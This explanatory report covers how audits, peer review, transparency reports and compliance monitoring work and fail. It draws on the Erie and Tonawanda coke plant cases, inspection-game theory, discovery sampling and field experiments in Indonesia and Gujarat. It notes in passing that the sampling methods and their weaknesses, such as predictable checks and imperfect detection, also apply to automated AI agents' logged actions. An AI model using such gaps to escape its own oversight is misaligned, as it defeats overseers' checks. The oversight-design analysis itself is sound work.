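# Audits, peer review and monitoring: how institutions are made observable, and how far the methods work on automated agents

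## What audits, peer review, reporting and monitoring each make visible

Audits, peer review, transparency reports and compliance monitoring are the main ways people learn how an organisation behaves when they cannot watch it themselves. They are needed because the people who run an organisation know more about it than others do. A factory's managers know more about its emissions than the neighbours do, and a company's directors know more about its accounts than the shareholders do. The overseer is the party that needs to know, such as a regulator, an owner, a funder or the public, and the overseen party is the organisation or person whose conduct is at issue. Accountants, scientific societies and factory inspectors developed these methods for human work. Governments and companies now also apply them to firms that build artificial intelligence and to automated agents, which are AI systems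 that use tools to act over many steps with little human direction.

### Hidden action and hidden information

Erie Coke Corporation ran a plant in Erie, Pennsylvania, that baked coal into coke, which is used to smelt iron. A continuous opacity monitor measured how much light the smoke in the stack blocked, and the company sent monitoring data to regulators each quarter. In June 2025, more than five years after the plant had closed, the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Clean Air Act. Employees had taken the caps off heating flues on top of the ovens, which let gas escape without passing the monitor, and the company had knowingly filed data that did not reflect its actual emissions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Erie Coke Corporation Pleads Guilty to Air Emissions Violations* (2025). A supervisor had already admitted pulling caps to lower the opacity readings,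 according to the department's *Former Erie Coke Employee Pleads Guilty to Violating the Clean Air Act* (2023). The monitor could measure the smoke in the stack accurately while gas left the plant by another route.

Kenneth Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) uses pollution control as one example of hidden action. The problem arises when the overseer cannot observe the action directly and the outcome depends partly on the action and partly on chance. If chance played no part, the overseer could infer the action from the outcome. But an action *a* fixes only the probability distribution *F*(*x* | *a*) of the outcome *x*, so the same *x* can follow from different actions. For example, benzene in the air around a coke plant may come from the plant, another factory or road traffic, and the wind changes the reading from hour to hour.

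Hidden information is a different problem, in which the overseen party knows something the overseer does not. The overseer may see exactly what the party does and still be unable to tell whether it was the right thing to do. Arrow's example is a planned economy, in which each production unit knows its own capacity better than the planners do and has a reason to understate it, because a low target is easier to meet.

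Both problems can occur at one plant, and they call for different remedies. A camera above the ovens at Erie would have exposed the missing caps, but the regulator would still have needed someone who knows coke ovens to judge whether the managers had chosen a sensible repair schedule for ovens in that condition.

Economists call the polluter the "agent" and society the "principal". In 1973 Stephen Ross defined an agent as someone who acts for, on behalf of or as a representative of another. Computer scientists now use the same word for software that acts. Because this report covers oversight of both companies and software, "agent" here always means an automated agent, to avoid confusion.

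Harris and Raviv (1979) pointed out that much of the early theory assumed either that everyone knows the action with certainty or that only the person who took it knows anything about it. They credited the economist Robert Townsend with a case in between, where one party can obtain the other's information at a cost. Holmstrom (1979) discussed monitors that catch shirking with some probability. Practical oversight nearly always combines the two, since checking has a cost and may fail to reveal what happened.

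### The four tools

In an audit, someone outside the work examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reprints a similar definition, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in its glossary entry *Audit*. The auditor may still belong to the organisation being audited. ISO calls an internal audit a first-party audit and divides external audits into second-party audits, typically by a customer examining a supplier, and third-party audits, by an independent body. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and an experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, India, has shown how much it affects what they report. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 made company audits a legal requirement in Britain.

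Peer review is the judgement of work or practice by people who do the same kind of work. The Royal Society in London began asking its fellows for written reports on submitted papers in the early 1830s, and journals, research funders and hospitals later adopted peer review.

A transparency report is an organisation's regular public account of its own conduct. A 1986 American law required factories to report yearly figures on their toxic releases for a public inventory. The term "transparency report" spread after 2010, when Google began publishing counts of government requests for its users' data.

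Compliance monitoring repeatedly or continuously measures whether conduct stays within a rule. Its precursors include the inspectors who visited textile mills under Britain's Factory Act of 1833. Today an instrument or a computer often does the measuring.

| Tool | Who looks | At what evidence | When | Against what standard | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Someone outside the work: an internal audit team, a customer, an independent firm, an inspectorate | Records, interviews, site visits and tests, usually of a sample | At intervals, or after a complaint | Criteria fixed beforehand, such as a law, a permit or an accounting standard | Whoever ordered the audit and the overseen party; sometimes the public |
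| Peer review | People who do the same kind of work | The work itself, or a description of how someone did it | Before publication, funding or approval; for professional practice, at intervals | Professional judgement, much of it unwritten | An editor, funder or professional body, often in confidence |
| Transparency report | The overseen party | Its own records and estimates | On a fixed cycle, usually yearly | A reporting format, often with no pass mark | Anyone |
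| Compliance monitoring | An instrument or an observer, often belonging to the overseen party | One measured quantity at a chosen point | Continuously or at short intervals | A rule, usually a numerical limit | The operator first, then the regulator |

A second coke plant, in Tonawanda near Buffalo, New York, was subject to most of these methods at once. According to the civil complaint in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America and State of New York v. Tonawanda Coke* (2015), the operator had to monitor the opacity of each stack at all times, check pumps for leaks every month, certify compliance at least once a year and file its toxic releases for the public inventory by 1 July. Inspectors also visited. For 2009 the company reported 6,754 pounds of benzene, a carcinogen. The Center for Public Integrity's *Where regulators failed citizens took action testing their own air*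 reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then made the company pay for a test that scanned the air with lasers and put the true rate at 91 tons a year, about 27 times as much.

The company may have calculated its figure rather than invented it. In *Air Pollution Enforcement Tools*, a set of slides from the EPA's air enforcement division, Fried compares the measured rate with the company's claim of 6 tons, which it had derived from emission factors, the standard averages used to convert a plant's activity into expected emissions. (Accounts differ on what the company reported; the Center for Public Integrity also mentions three to five tons.) These averages describe a typical plant, but at Tonawanda employees had plugged leaking pipes with wooden pegs and strips of cloth, and two thirds of the benzene came from the process area, where such leaks were common. A stack monitor would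 also have missed these leaks because they were not in the stack. Reporting and monitoring can therefore both comply with the rules and still miss most of the pollution. The overseen party is also unaware of some of what an overseer cannot see, and a duty to disclose cannot reveal it.

Peer review played little part in either case, though the preparation of the laser test involved something close to it. The company's consultants, the EPA and the state developed the test protocol together, consulting Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and the EPA approved it before measurements began. Specialists can find weaknesses in a method that no permit condition mentions. But they judge only what they are given, so reading a protocol would not show them that a foreman had uncapped a flue.

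### Missed violations and false alarms

Every check can miss a violation or report one where there is none, which is a false alarm. How many violations go unfound depends on coverage, the share of cases, sites or actions checked, and on the detection rate, the probability that a check finds a violation when one is present.

Tonawanda had problems with both coverage and detection. Coverage was poor because the area had no air monitors that could detect the benzene, and the first evidence came in 2004 from residents who collected air samples in home-made buckets. Inspectors did visit the plant, but for years they failed to notice that its quench towers, where water cools the hot coke, lacked the baffles that the permit required to catch particles. Ron Snyder, a former plant supervisor, told investigators that an inspector had only to look up to see that they were missing. He also said that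 when workers expected inspectors, they adjusted a pressure relief valve so that it would not vent gas during the visit. More visits of the same sort would have increased coverage but not the detection rate. In April 2009 state and federal inspectors arrived unannounced, stayed a week and caught a worker trying to change the valve's setting.

The plant's owner maintained that the state had raised a false alarm, and blamed the benzene on nearby highways. His argument had some basis, since about 50 industrial polluters held air permits in Tonawanda and a bucket sample doesn't show where the benzene in it came from. Better measurements then weakened his case. In April 2009 the EPA plotted benzene readings against wind direction, which pointed to the plant, and the laser test of the whole site followed in May 2010.

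Even then the annual figure stayed in dispute. The company's consultants, Conestoga-Rovers & Associates, objected that nobody could reliably derive a yearly rate from the test, because the readings varied widely, the test lasted only four days and the weather covered a limited range of conditions. This is a fair criticism of the number, but it matters less for the regulatory question. AIST's *Tonawanda Coke Found by EPA to be Significant Source of Benzene* explains that a plant emitting more than 10 tons a year of a single air toxic counts as a "major source" and faces stricter rules. The estimate would have had to be nine times too high for the plant to fall below that threshold.

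Some invented numbers show how the quantities combine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 factories break a rule and that an inspectorate visits 200 of the 1,000, chosen at random. Coverage is 20%, and the visits will reach about 20 violators. If the detection rate is 75%, inspectors find 15 of them. The chance that any one violator is caught is the product of the two rates:

coverage × detection rate = 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15

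Of the 85 violators who escape, 80 were never visited and five were visited but not caught. Whether a 15% chance of being caught deters anyone also depends on the penalty. If inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of the 180 compliant factories they visit, they raise nine false alarms, so nine of their 24 accusations are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 factories were breaking the rule, the same inspectors would catch three violators and wrongly accuse about ten compliant factories. With the same inspection accuracy, the rarer the violation, the larger the share of accusations that are false.

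With a given instrument, an overseer can usually miss fewer violations only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. New York limits smoke from a coke plant's waste heat stack to an average opacity of 20%. A regulator who investigated every reading of 15% or higher would miss fewer violations but investigate more plants that had done nothing wrong. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it costs money.

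### Recorded, observed and provable conduct

An institution can hold a record of conduct that its overseer has not seen. *Erie Coke Corp. & Officer Indicted for Violating Clean Air Act*, by the campaign group GASP, quotes an indictment alleging that Erie Coke's plant superintendent ordered workers to open the flues. The superintendent allegedly gave these orders in person, by radio and sometimes in writing, in a log book that foremen used to pass information between shifts. If the allegation is right, the plant held a written record of the scheme while regulators were reading quarterly data that did not show it.

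Observation without proof is just as common. In 2008 Snyder described a long list of practices to state officials, including making a dirtier grade of coke at night and, when the power failed, having to open the ovens and release untreated gas. An inspector took notes, but Snyder said he then heard nothing for more than a year. The state now had a detailed first-hand account, but it came from a former employee who had left when the owner wanted to demote him, and a court would have wanted more evidence.

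Contract theorists make the same distinction between what the parties can observe and what they can verify to a third party. A buyer and a seller may both know that the goods were poor and still be unable to make payment depend on quality, because no judge could establish it afterwards. In *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, Hart and Moore (1998) acknowledged that the formal theory had been criticized almost from the start for lacking rigorous foundations, and built a model to supply them. The practical distinction doesn't depend on whether that model succeeds.

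Arrow noted that superiors judge executives, and professors judge students, on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. Peer reviewers make similar judgments, so a reviewer may be quite sure that a piece of work is careless but have no way to demonstrate it to an outsider. An audit fixes its criteria beforehand and keeps its evidence, so outsiders can check its findings, but it may miss faults that the criteria do not mention.

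Criminal courts require the most demanding standard of proof. Prosecutors say Clean Air Act cases are hard to prove because they are complex, and fewer than 800 had led to fines or prison time between 1990 and the early 2010s, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Clean air case yields rare criminal convictions in New York*. In 2013 the Tonawanda jury convicted the company on 14 counts and its environmental manager on 15, including obstruction of justice for telling an employee to conceal the valve's emissions from inspectors. It acquitted both on four others. TribLive's *Erie Coke fined $700,000 in sentence that ends environmental case, divides courtroom* (2025) reports that the eight-count indictment at Erie ended in a plea to two counts and a $700,000 fine. The prosecutor said this was essentially all the money the company had left. The superintendent, who had pleaded not guilty,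 entered a programme that spares him prosecution if he completes a year of supervision, and the judge dismissed the case against the supervisor who had confessed and cooperated. The company's lawyer still denied that it had fostered a culture of noncompliance.

An overseer does not need that standard for every decision. Setting a high threshold for conviction means choosing to miss some violations in order to avoid false alarms. That makes sense when the result may be prison, but much less sense when it is a request for better data. The wind-direction readings at Tonawanda would probably not have been enough to convict anyone, but on Fried's account they justified ordering the laser test.

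## Deciding how many cases to check, and which

In the example of 1,000 factories, inspectors had a 15% chance of catching any one violator. Whether that chance deters a factory depends on what it would gain by breaking the rule and what it would lose if caught.

### How much checking deters a violation

Let *g* be the gain from a violation and *F* the penalty. An inspector visits with probability *p* and, if there is a violation, finds it with probability *d*, the detection rate. The factory keeps *g* either way and pays *F* with probability *p* × *d*, so breaking the rule brings in *g* − *pdF* on average. Complying brings in nothing extra. The factory therefore has no financial reason to break the rule when

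p · d · F ≥ g

Dividing both sides by *d* · *F* gives the lowest inspection rate that deters. Suppose the gain is 100,000, the penalty is 1,000,000 and inspectors find half of the violations they visit:

p ≥ g / (d · F) = 100,000 / (0.5 × 1,000,000) = 0.20

The regulator has to inspect at least 20% of cases. If it also confiscated the gain from anyone it caught, about 18% would be enough. In the factory example, where the chance of capture is 15%, the penalty would have to be nearly seven times the gain.

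Inspections cost money and fines cost little, so a regulator can save money by raising *F* and lowering *p*. The economist Gary Becker suggested this in 1968, and *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) summarises his idea as combining the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of capture. But a penalty cannot exceed what the violator can pay, and Erie Coke's fine had more or less reached that limit. A low detection rate is an even stricter limit. With the figures above, even inspecting every case would not deter violations if *d* fell below 10%.

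The condition also assumes that the factory is risk-neutral and knows *p*. A manager who dreads prison will comply at a lower inspection rate. One who believes inspectors never come won't comply, however high the rate, until somebody corrects that belief, so it helps to tell people how often to expect a check.

### When the inspector responds too

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that it depends on how people behave, because the police decide whether to patrol partly by how many drivers speed. He called treating an opponent's choice as a fixed probability the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he had only nature to deal with until he found a footprint. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, model the choices of both the inspector and the inspected. They grew out of work on arms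 control in the 1960s, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

In the simplest version, an overseer and an overseen party choose at the same time. An inspection costs the overseer *c*, and catching a violation is worth *R*. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the payoffs for inspections that never miss. Adding a detection rate *d* changes them to these:

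| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Party violates | Party: *g* − *dF*; overseer: *dR* − *c* | Party: *g*; overseer: 0 |
| Party complies | Party: 0; overseer: −*c* | Party: 0; overseer: 0 |

If *dF* is larger than *g* and *dR* is larger than *c*, a party that is sure to be inspected does better by complying, and an overseer that is sure of a violation does better by inspecting. No pair of fixed choices is then stable. If the overseer always inspects, the party complies. If the party always complies, the overseer gains nothing from inspecting and stops. The party then violates, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other side's two options equally good.

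To find it, let *r* be the probability of a violation. The overseer is indifferent between inspecting and staying at home when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of the visit, *r* · *d* · *R* = *c*. The party is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain, *p* · *d* · *F* = *g*. Hence

r = c / (d · R)  and  p = g / (d · F)

The inspection rate is the same 20% as before. If a visit costs 5,000, has a 0.5 chance of detecting a violation that exists, and a catch is worth 100,000, the violation rate is 5,000 / (0.5 × 100,000), or 10%. One visit in 20 then finds a violation, and that catch is worth exactly what the 20 visits cost.

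In these formulas, the violation rate does not depend on the penalty. Suppose the legislature doubles *F* to 2,000,000. At first fewer parties violate. Inspectors then find violations less often, inspections are no longer worth their cost, and the overseer cuts back. Once the inspection rate has fallen to 10%, the expected penalty is again 100,000 and violations are back at 10%, so the only lasting effect of the tougher law is fewer inspections. Tsebelis proved that rewards for compliance also leave the violation rate unchanged, since they too make the party less inclined to violate and so lead the overseer to inspect less. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect: when two sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

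In this game, violations fall when visits cost less, the overseer values catches more, or detection improves. Raising *d* from 50% to 100% would halve both the violation rate and the inspection rate. This is a reason to spend on instruments and training before tougher statutes.

Other economists attacked the result almost at once, and their strongest objection was about timing. According to Franckx, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen replied in 1992 that police forces announce a policy and stick to it, rather than choosing at the same moment as criminals. In the example, an overseer who inspects 20% of cases without commitment faces violations in 10% of cases. An overseer who credibly promises to inspect 21% faces none, because violating now loses money on average. Von Stengel (2016) proves a version of this in *Recursive Inspection Games* for inspections spread over many periods. With commitment,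 the penalty matters again because it affects how much inspection is needed for full compliance. Doubling the penalty lowers the required coverage to a little over 10%.

The promise is hard to keep. If everyone complies, each visit costs 5,000 and finds nothing, and whoever controls the budget will ask why the visits continue. The result also holds only if the overseer prefers compliance to catching a violation, and an inspectorate rewarded for the number of violations it catches has no reason to want full compliance. For the first problem, von Stengel proposes a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose odds others can verify. Brazil used public lotteries in this way to choose which municipalities to audit. A statute that fixes a minimum inspection rate partly serves the same purpose.

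Von Stengel's model also shows the risk of an inspection budget that can run out. In a case with two periods and one inspection, a party wants to violate once, and the penalty equals the gain. The overseer should inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save the visit for the second. A party that violates in the first period then succeeds two times in three and is penalized one time in three, for an average profit of a third of the gain. A party that waits can violate safely only if the inspection has already happened, which is true one time in three, so its average profit is the same. If the overseer commits to this strategy in advance, the party complies while an inspection remains and violates once none does. A company that can count the year's visits therefore knows when it can violate safely. To prevent this, some chance of another visit should remain after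 every visit, including the last one planned.

The dispute was also about whether the choices are all-or-nothing. Tsebelis's drivers either speed or do not, but a factory can choose how much to spend on pollution control and an agency can choose how hard to look. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen showed that when both choose along a continuous scale, penalties do affect violations even without commitment. Tsebelis answered in 1993 with a model in which even large changes in penalties left criminals' behaviour unchanged, and attributed his critics' result to the shape of their payoff functions. In Franckx's own model, which has several levels of compliance and a fine for each, small changes in the fines do not alter how often a firm picks each level, but large ones can change which levels it chooses among. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) had already concluded that Tsebelis's claim holds in some cases and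 fails in others.

Ishikawa and Fontanari dropped the assumption that anyone calculates an equilibrium. In their simulations, 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors copy peers who did better in the last round. Crime nearly always disappeared when penalties were very high and, oddly, when they were barely above the gain from crime. Middling penalties did worst. If inspectors were extremely scarce, penalties stopped mattering. These findings depend heavily on the imitation rule, under which nobody can take up a strategy that has died out, whereas a real factory manager can think of cheating even when no one else cheats.

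The commitment argument is the most useful of these for someone designing oversight. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter by inspection theorists, notes that those who face inspection behave legally in the vast majority of cases. Commitment would explain this, but a mixed equilibrium with cheap and accurate inspections would look much the same. Before relying on a higher penalty in order to inspect less often, an overseer should ask who could stop the inspection rate from gradually falling afterwards.

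### What a clean sample supports

An overseer may also check in order to learn how common violations are. If a share *r* of all cases breaks the rule, one case drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* cases are all clean with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n

Auditors call the use of this formula discovery sampling. Suppose an auditor draws 59 invoices and finds nothing wrong. If 5% of invoices were bad, a sample of 59 would contain at least one bad invoice 95.2% of the time, so the clean result supports the claim "under 5%" at 95% confidence. To support "under 1%", the auditor needs 299 clean invoices. Dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate sample size, which is 60 for 5% and 300 for 1%.

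A 95% confidence level means that if the true rate is 5% or more, the procedure will wrongly pass the invoices at most one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 5% also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

Once a collection is large, its size hardly affects how many invoices the auditor needs to check, so 59 work as well for a million as for ten thousand. A small collection needs fewer. If five of 100 invoices are bad, a random sample of 45 drawn without replacement will include at least one of them 95% of the time. If one invoice in a sample of 59 is bad, the auditor can claim only that under about 8% of the collection is bad, and would need a sample of 93 with no more than one bad invoice to claim under 5%. An auditor who keeps drawing until the figures look acceptable no longer has 95% confidence, because the formula applies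 to a sample size fixed in advance.

Conclusions from a sample depend mainly on two assumptions, that the cases were chosen at random and that they go wrong independently of one another. If the overseen party can choose the sample, predict it or prepare for it, clean results show only that it prepared well, as workers at Tonawanda did. When errors cluster by clerk, 59 invoices from one honest clerk reveal little about another clerk's invoices.

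The formula's other assumption is that inspectors detect every violation in the cases they check. An inspector who detects only half of them will see a 5% violation rate as 2.5%. If *d* is the share of violations detected, replacing *r* with *d* × *r* in the formula raises the number of clean cases required from 59 to 119 for a 5% rate, and from 299 to 598 for a 1% rate. Very often nobody knows *d*. The inspectors who overlooked Tonawanda's missing baffles would have reported no violation on that point however many times they visited. The formula also applies to a sample of an automated agent's logged actions, with the same two weaknesses.

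### What happened when overseers checked more

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of making audits certain. The field experiment covered 608 villages on Java in 2003 and 2004, each about to surface a dirt road under a national programme that gave a typical village about $8,800. Before construction began, Olken told a randomly selected group of villages that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their road. The others kept the usual audit chance of about 4%, at which a penalty would have to be at least 25 times the gain to deter corruption.

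Olken measured theft separately from the audits, since he was testing their effect. Engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team used this information to estimate what each road had cost to build. The difference between that estimate and what the village had reported was the missing spending. Some material is lost even in honest building, so the team built its own test roads to calibrate the measure.

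Making an audit certain reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Each audit cost about $500, and J-PAL estimates a net benefit to the village of $245 per audit after all costs and transfers. The result is more impressive because the audit agency had a reputation for corruption.

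Still, nearly a fifth of the money went missing in villages where *p* was already 1, so the shortfall in deterrence must have been due to *d* and *F*. Olken found that most of what the auditors reported was procedural and would not have proved theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The main sanction was embarrassment, since auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Officials who were soon up for election responded most. In audited villages, project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, so nepotism may have replaced some of the theft.

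Olken also tested a cheaper alternative. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for the money, and in some of those villages it also distributed anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose, but missing spending fell little on average. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had their own reasons to watch. They had no effect on missing spending on materials, which made up about three quarters of the cost and which no single villager gained much by checking. Comment forms helped only where schools distributed them, bypassing the village government.

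A reanalysis by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), *Monitoring Corruption*, qualifies this by separating the villages with certain audits from the rest. In villages with neither audits nor invitations, 30.3% of spending was missing. Where schools distributed the invitations and there was no certain audit, 21.2% was missing, close to the 19.2% in villages with a certain audit alone. Combining the two brought no further gain, and villagers spoke up less at meetings when they knew an auditor was coming. *Monitoring Corruption* estimates that participation alone was almost three times as cost-effective as auditing. The groups are small once divided this way, and invitations sent through neighbourhood heads achieved very little, so the results are more a reason to run another trial than to replace auditors. But the small average effect in Olken's paper probably understates what residents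 can do when no one else is checking.

The Indonesian experiment raised coverage from almost no cases to all of them. Most overseers don't have the resources to do that, so it matters where they send additional visits. In Gujarat, in western India, the pollution regulator was inspecting plants about half as often as its rules required. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a sample of 960 plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). For two years, half of the plants received extra inspections, which the researchers had the regulator assign at random, regardless of which plants it suspected.

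Inspections of the selected plants more than doubled, and so did the share of plants cited for breaking pollution limits. But in an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) report that compliance rose by only four percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance, and that average emissions did not fall significantly. The extra visits did not increase the number of extreme polluters found (plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit).

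The deterrence condition helps to explain why. The Gujarat regulator could close plants, and its closures lasted a median of 24 days, but it mostly reserved such penalties for extreme polluters. A plant slightly over the limit could expect only a letter, and doubling *p* does little when *F* is close to zero. The regulator was already inspecting the plants it thought dirtiest, some as often as ten times a year, while it inspected half of all plants less than once a year. The random visits therefore went mostly to plants that were unlikely to face a serious penalty.

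Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspecting a plant the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as inspecting one chosen at random. This ratio comes from a model, with key parameters estimated from a trial in Gujarat, rather than from a direct experimental comparison. The model assumes that the regulator chooses plants using an imperfect signal of pollution and tries to minimize emissions. The ratio would be lower for a regulator that used its discretion to spare friends or collect bribes. Even in Gujarat, the researchers judged the regulator's information about pollution to be poor and expected better monitoring to reduce emissions.

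Random inspections can make workplaces safer. California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a U.S. House committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs or wages and no harm to sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

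Only random selection made this comparison possible. Ordinary inspections often follow an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have worse records than others, and simply comparing the two groups would make inspections seem to make workplaces more dangerous. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection would make inspections look more effective than they are, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one even without an inspection.

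The Californian and Indian results conflict less than they seem to. The Californian study compared a random inspection with none, whereas plants in Gujarat went from some inspections to about twice as many, and the first visit may well do more than the second. The firms' incentives also differ. Injuries cost a firm money, so a manager who learns of an unguarded machine may be glad to fix it, but a chemical plant saves money by polluting. Where violations come partly from ignorance, a visit can help even without the threat of a penalty.

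### Dividing visits between random and targeted checks

In the factory example, 200 random visits with a detection rate of 75% caught 15 of the 100 violators among 1,000 factories. Suppose the inspectorate also has a risk score based on complaints and past results, and 30% of the factories with the highest scores are violators. It makes 60 visits at random and 140 to high scorers. The random visits catch four or five violators and the targeted ones about 31, or about 36 in total.

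The targeted visits are meant to catch violators and stop the worst harm. They can't be used to estimate how many violators there are, since applying their results to the whole industry would suggest that 300 factories were breaking the rule. The 60 random visits give an unbiased but rough estimate, because they could easily catch as few as one violator or as many as nine. They also test the risk score. If random visits to low-scoring factories find violations about as often as targeted visits do, the score is worthless. Inspectors who made only targeted visits would not discover this, because they would miss the violations at low-scoring factories.

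A random share of this size deters little by itself. A factory with a low score has a 6% chance of a random visit and a 4.5% chance of getting caught, so the penalty would have to be about 22 times the gain to deter it. If low-risk factories need deterring, the inspectorate has to raise the random share to *g* / (*d* · *F*) or detect more on each visit.

A workable rule is to draw the random share first, from every case, including those that look safe. The share should be large enough to support the claim the overseer wants to make, which takes 59 checks for "under 5%", 299 for "under 1%", and more if inspectors miss problems. The overseer should publish the rate, keep the names and dates secret, and not let anyone swap a dull case for an interesting one. The remaining visits should go to the cases where the overseer expects the most harm and is prepared to impose a heavy penalty.

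## Choosing and paying the auditor

Inspectors paid by a regulator have little reason to please the factories they inspect. But few regulators can afford enough inspectors, so many laws require organizations to hire their own private auditors and submit the reports. The auditors' income then depends on the organizations they check. Listed companies hire the accountants who audit their books, chemical plants hire the engineers who sample their waste water, and bond issuers hire the agencies that rate them.

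### Why a client can influence its auditor

Take an auditor whose client is breaking a rule. The auditor can do the work and report the violation, or skip the work and certify that all is well. Let *V* be the profit it expects from this client in future, and *q* the probability that an honest report loses the client. Skipping the work also saves its cost, *m*. But with probability *b* somebody exposes the false report, and the auditor then loses *L* through fines, lawsuits or a cancelled licence. Honesty pays when

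b · L ≥ q · V + m

Suppose, with invented figures, *V* is 50,000, *q* is 0.6, *m* is 20,000 and *L* is 200,000. The right-hand side is then 50,000, so deterring the auditor requires at least a 25% chance that a false report will be exposed. If the client has no say in who audits it next year, *q* falls to zero and a 10% chance is enough. Some checking of the auditor is still necessary, because an auditor who cannot lose the client can still save money by skipping the work.

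An overseer can change each of these terms:

| Decision | Usual arrangement | More independent arrangement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The client's managers | The overseer, a lottery, or at least a committee of outside directors | Lowers *q* |
| Who pays | The client, directly | A central pool or the overseer | Lowers *q*, since the client cannot withhold the money |
| What kind of fee | Negotiated, and sometimes contingent on the result | Flat, fixed in advance and high enough to cover the work | Removes the reward for a favourable result |
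| How long | As long as the client likes | A fixed term, then rotation | Lowers *V* |
| What other business | The auditor also sells the client advice | A ban or a limit | Lowers *V* |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody, or a licensing body that acts on complaints | Back-checks (independent repeats of a sample of audits), with pay or licences that depend on them | Raises *b* and *L* |

The formula assumes that auditors lie deliberately. Max Bazerman and his co-authors argued in 1997 and 2002 that much of the bias is unconscious, and that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial even if they try. If so, penalties would achieve less than the formula implies, and keeping auditors at a distance from their clients would achieve more.

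### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat set up India's first scheme of private environmental audits, because inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent the readings to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to renew their certificates every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

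*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit on average, and some auditors would supply a report for 10,000 to 15,000. Taking and analysing the required samples cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type. Many auditors must therefore have left out some of the measurements.

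The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants at the same points, usually within a couple of weeks.

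In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check by the standard deviation of the back-checks, so that they could average across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

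Near the end of the second year the engineers also back-checked plants in the old system. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%. The difference, 29% of all readings, is the study's measure of false compliance. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where a made-up number attracts little attention. For soot and dust from boiler stacks, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

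The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new one, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from better auditors signing up. This result also counts against the strongest version of Bazerman's argument, since auditors who had been writing convenient reports wrote fewer of them once their incentives changed. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39% of soot and dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

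About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system than among those in the old one. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which were the ones at risk of closure. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the average effect, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think those readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

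Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. With back-checks alone, the plant can still look for a lenient auditor. Two results hint at the effects of individual parts. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, after drifting down during the first year, and auditors in the old system reported more accurately after an unexpected back-check. But accuracy pay could vary by at most 17,500 rupees, less than the roughly 26,000 an auditor could save by not visiting or sampling, so auditors probably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate.

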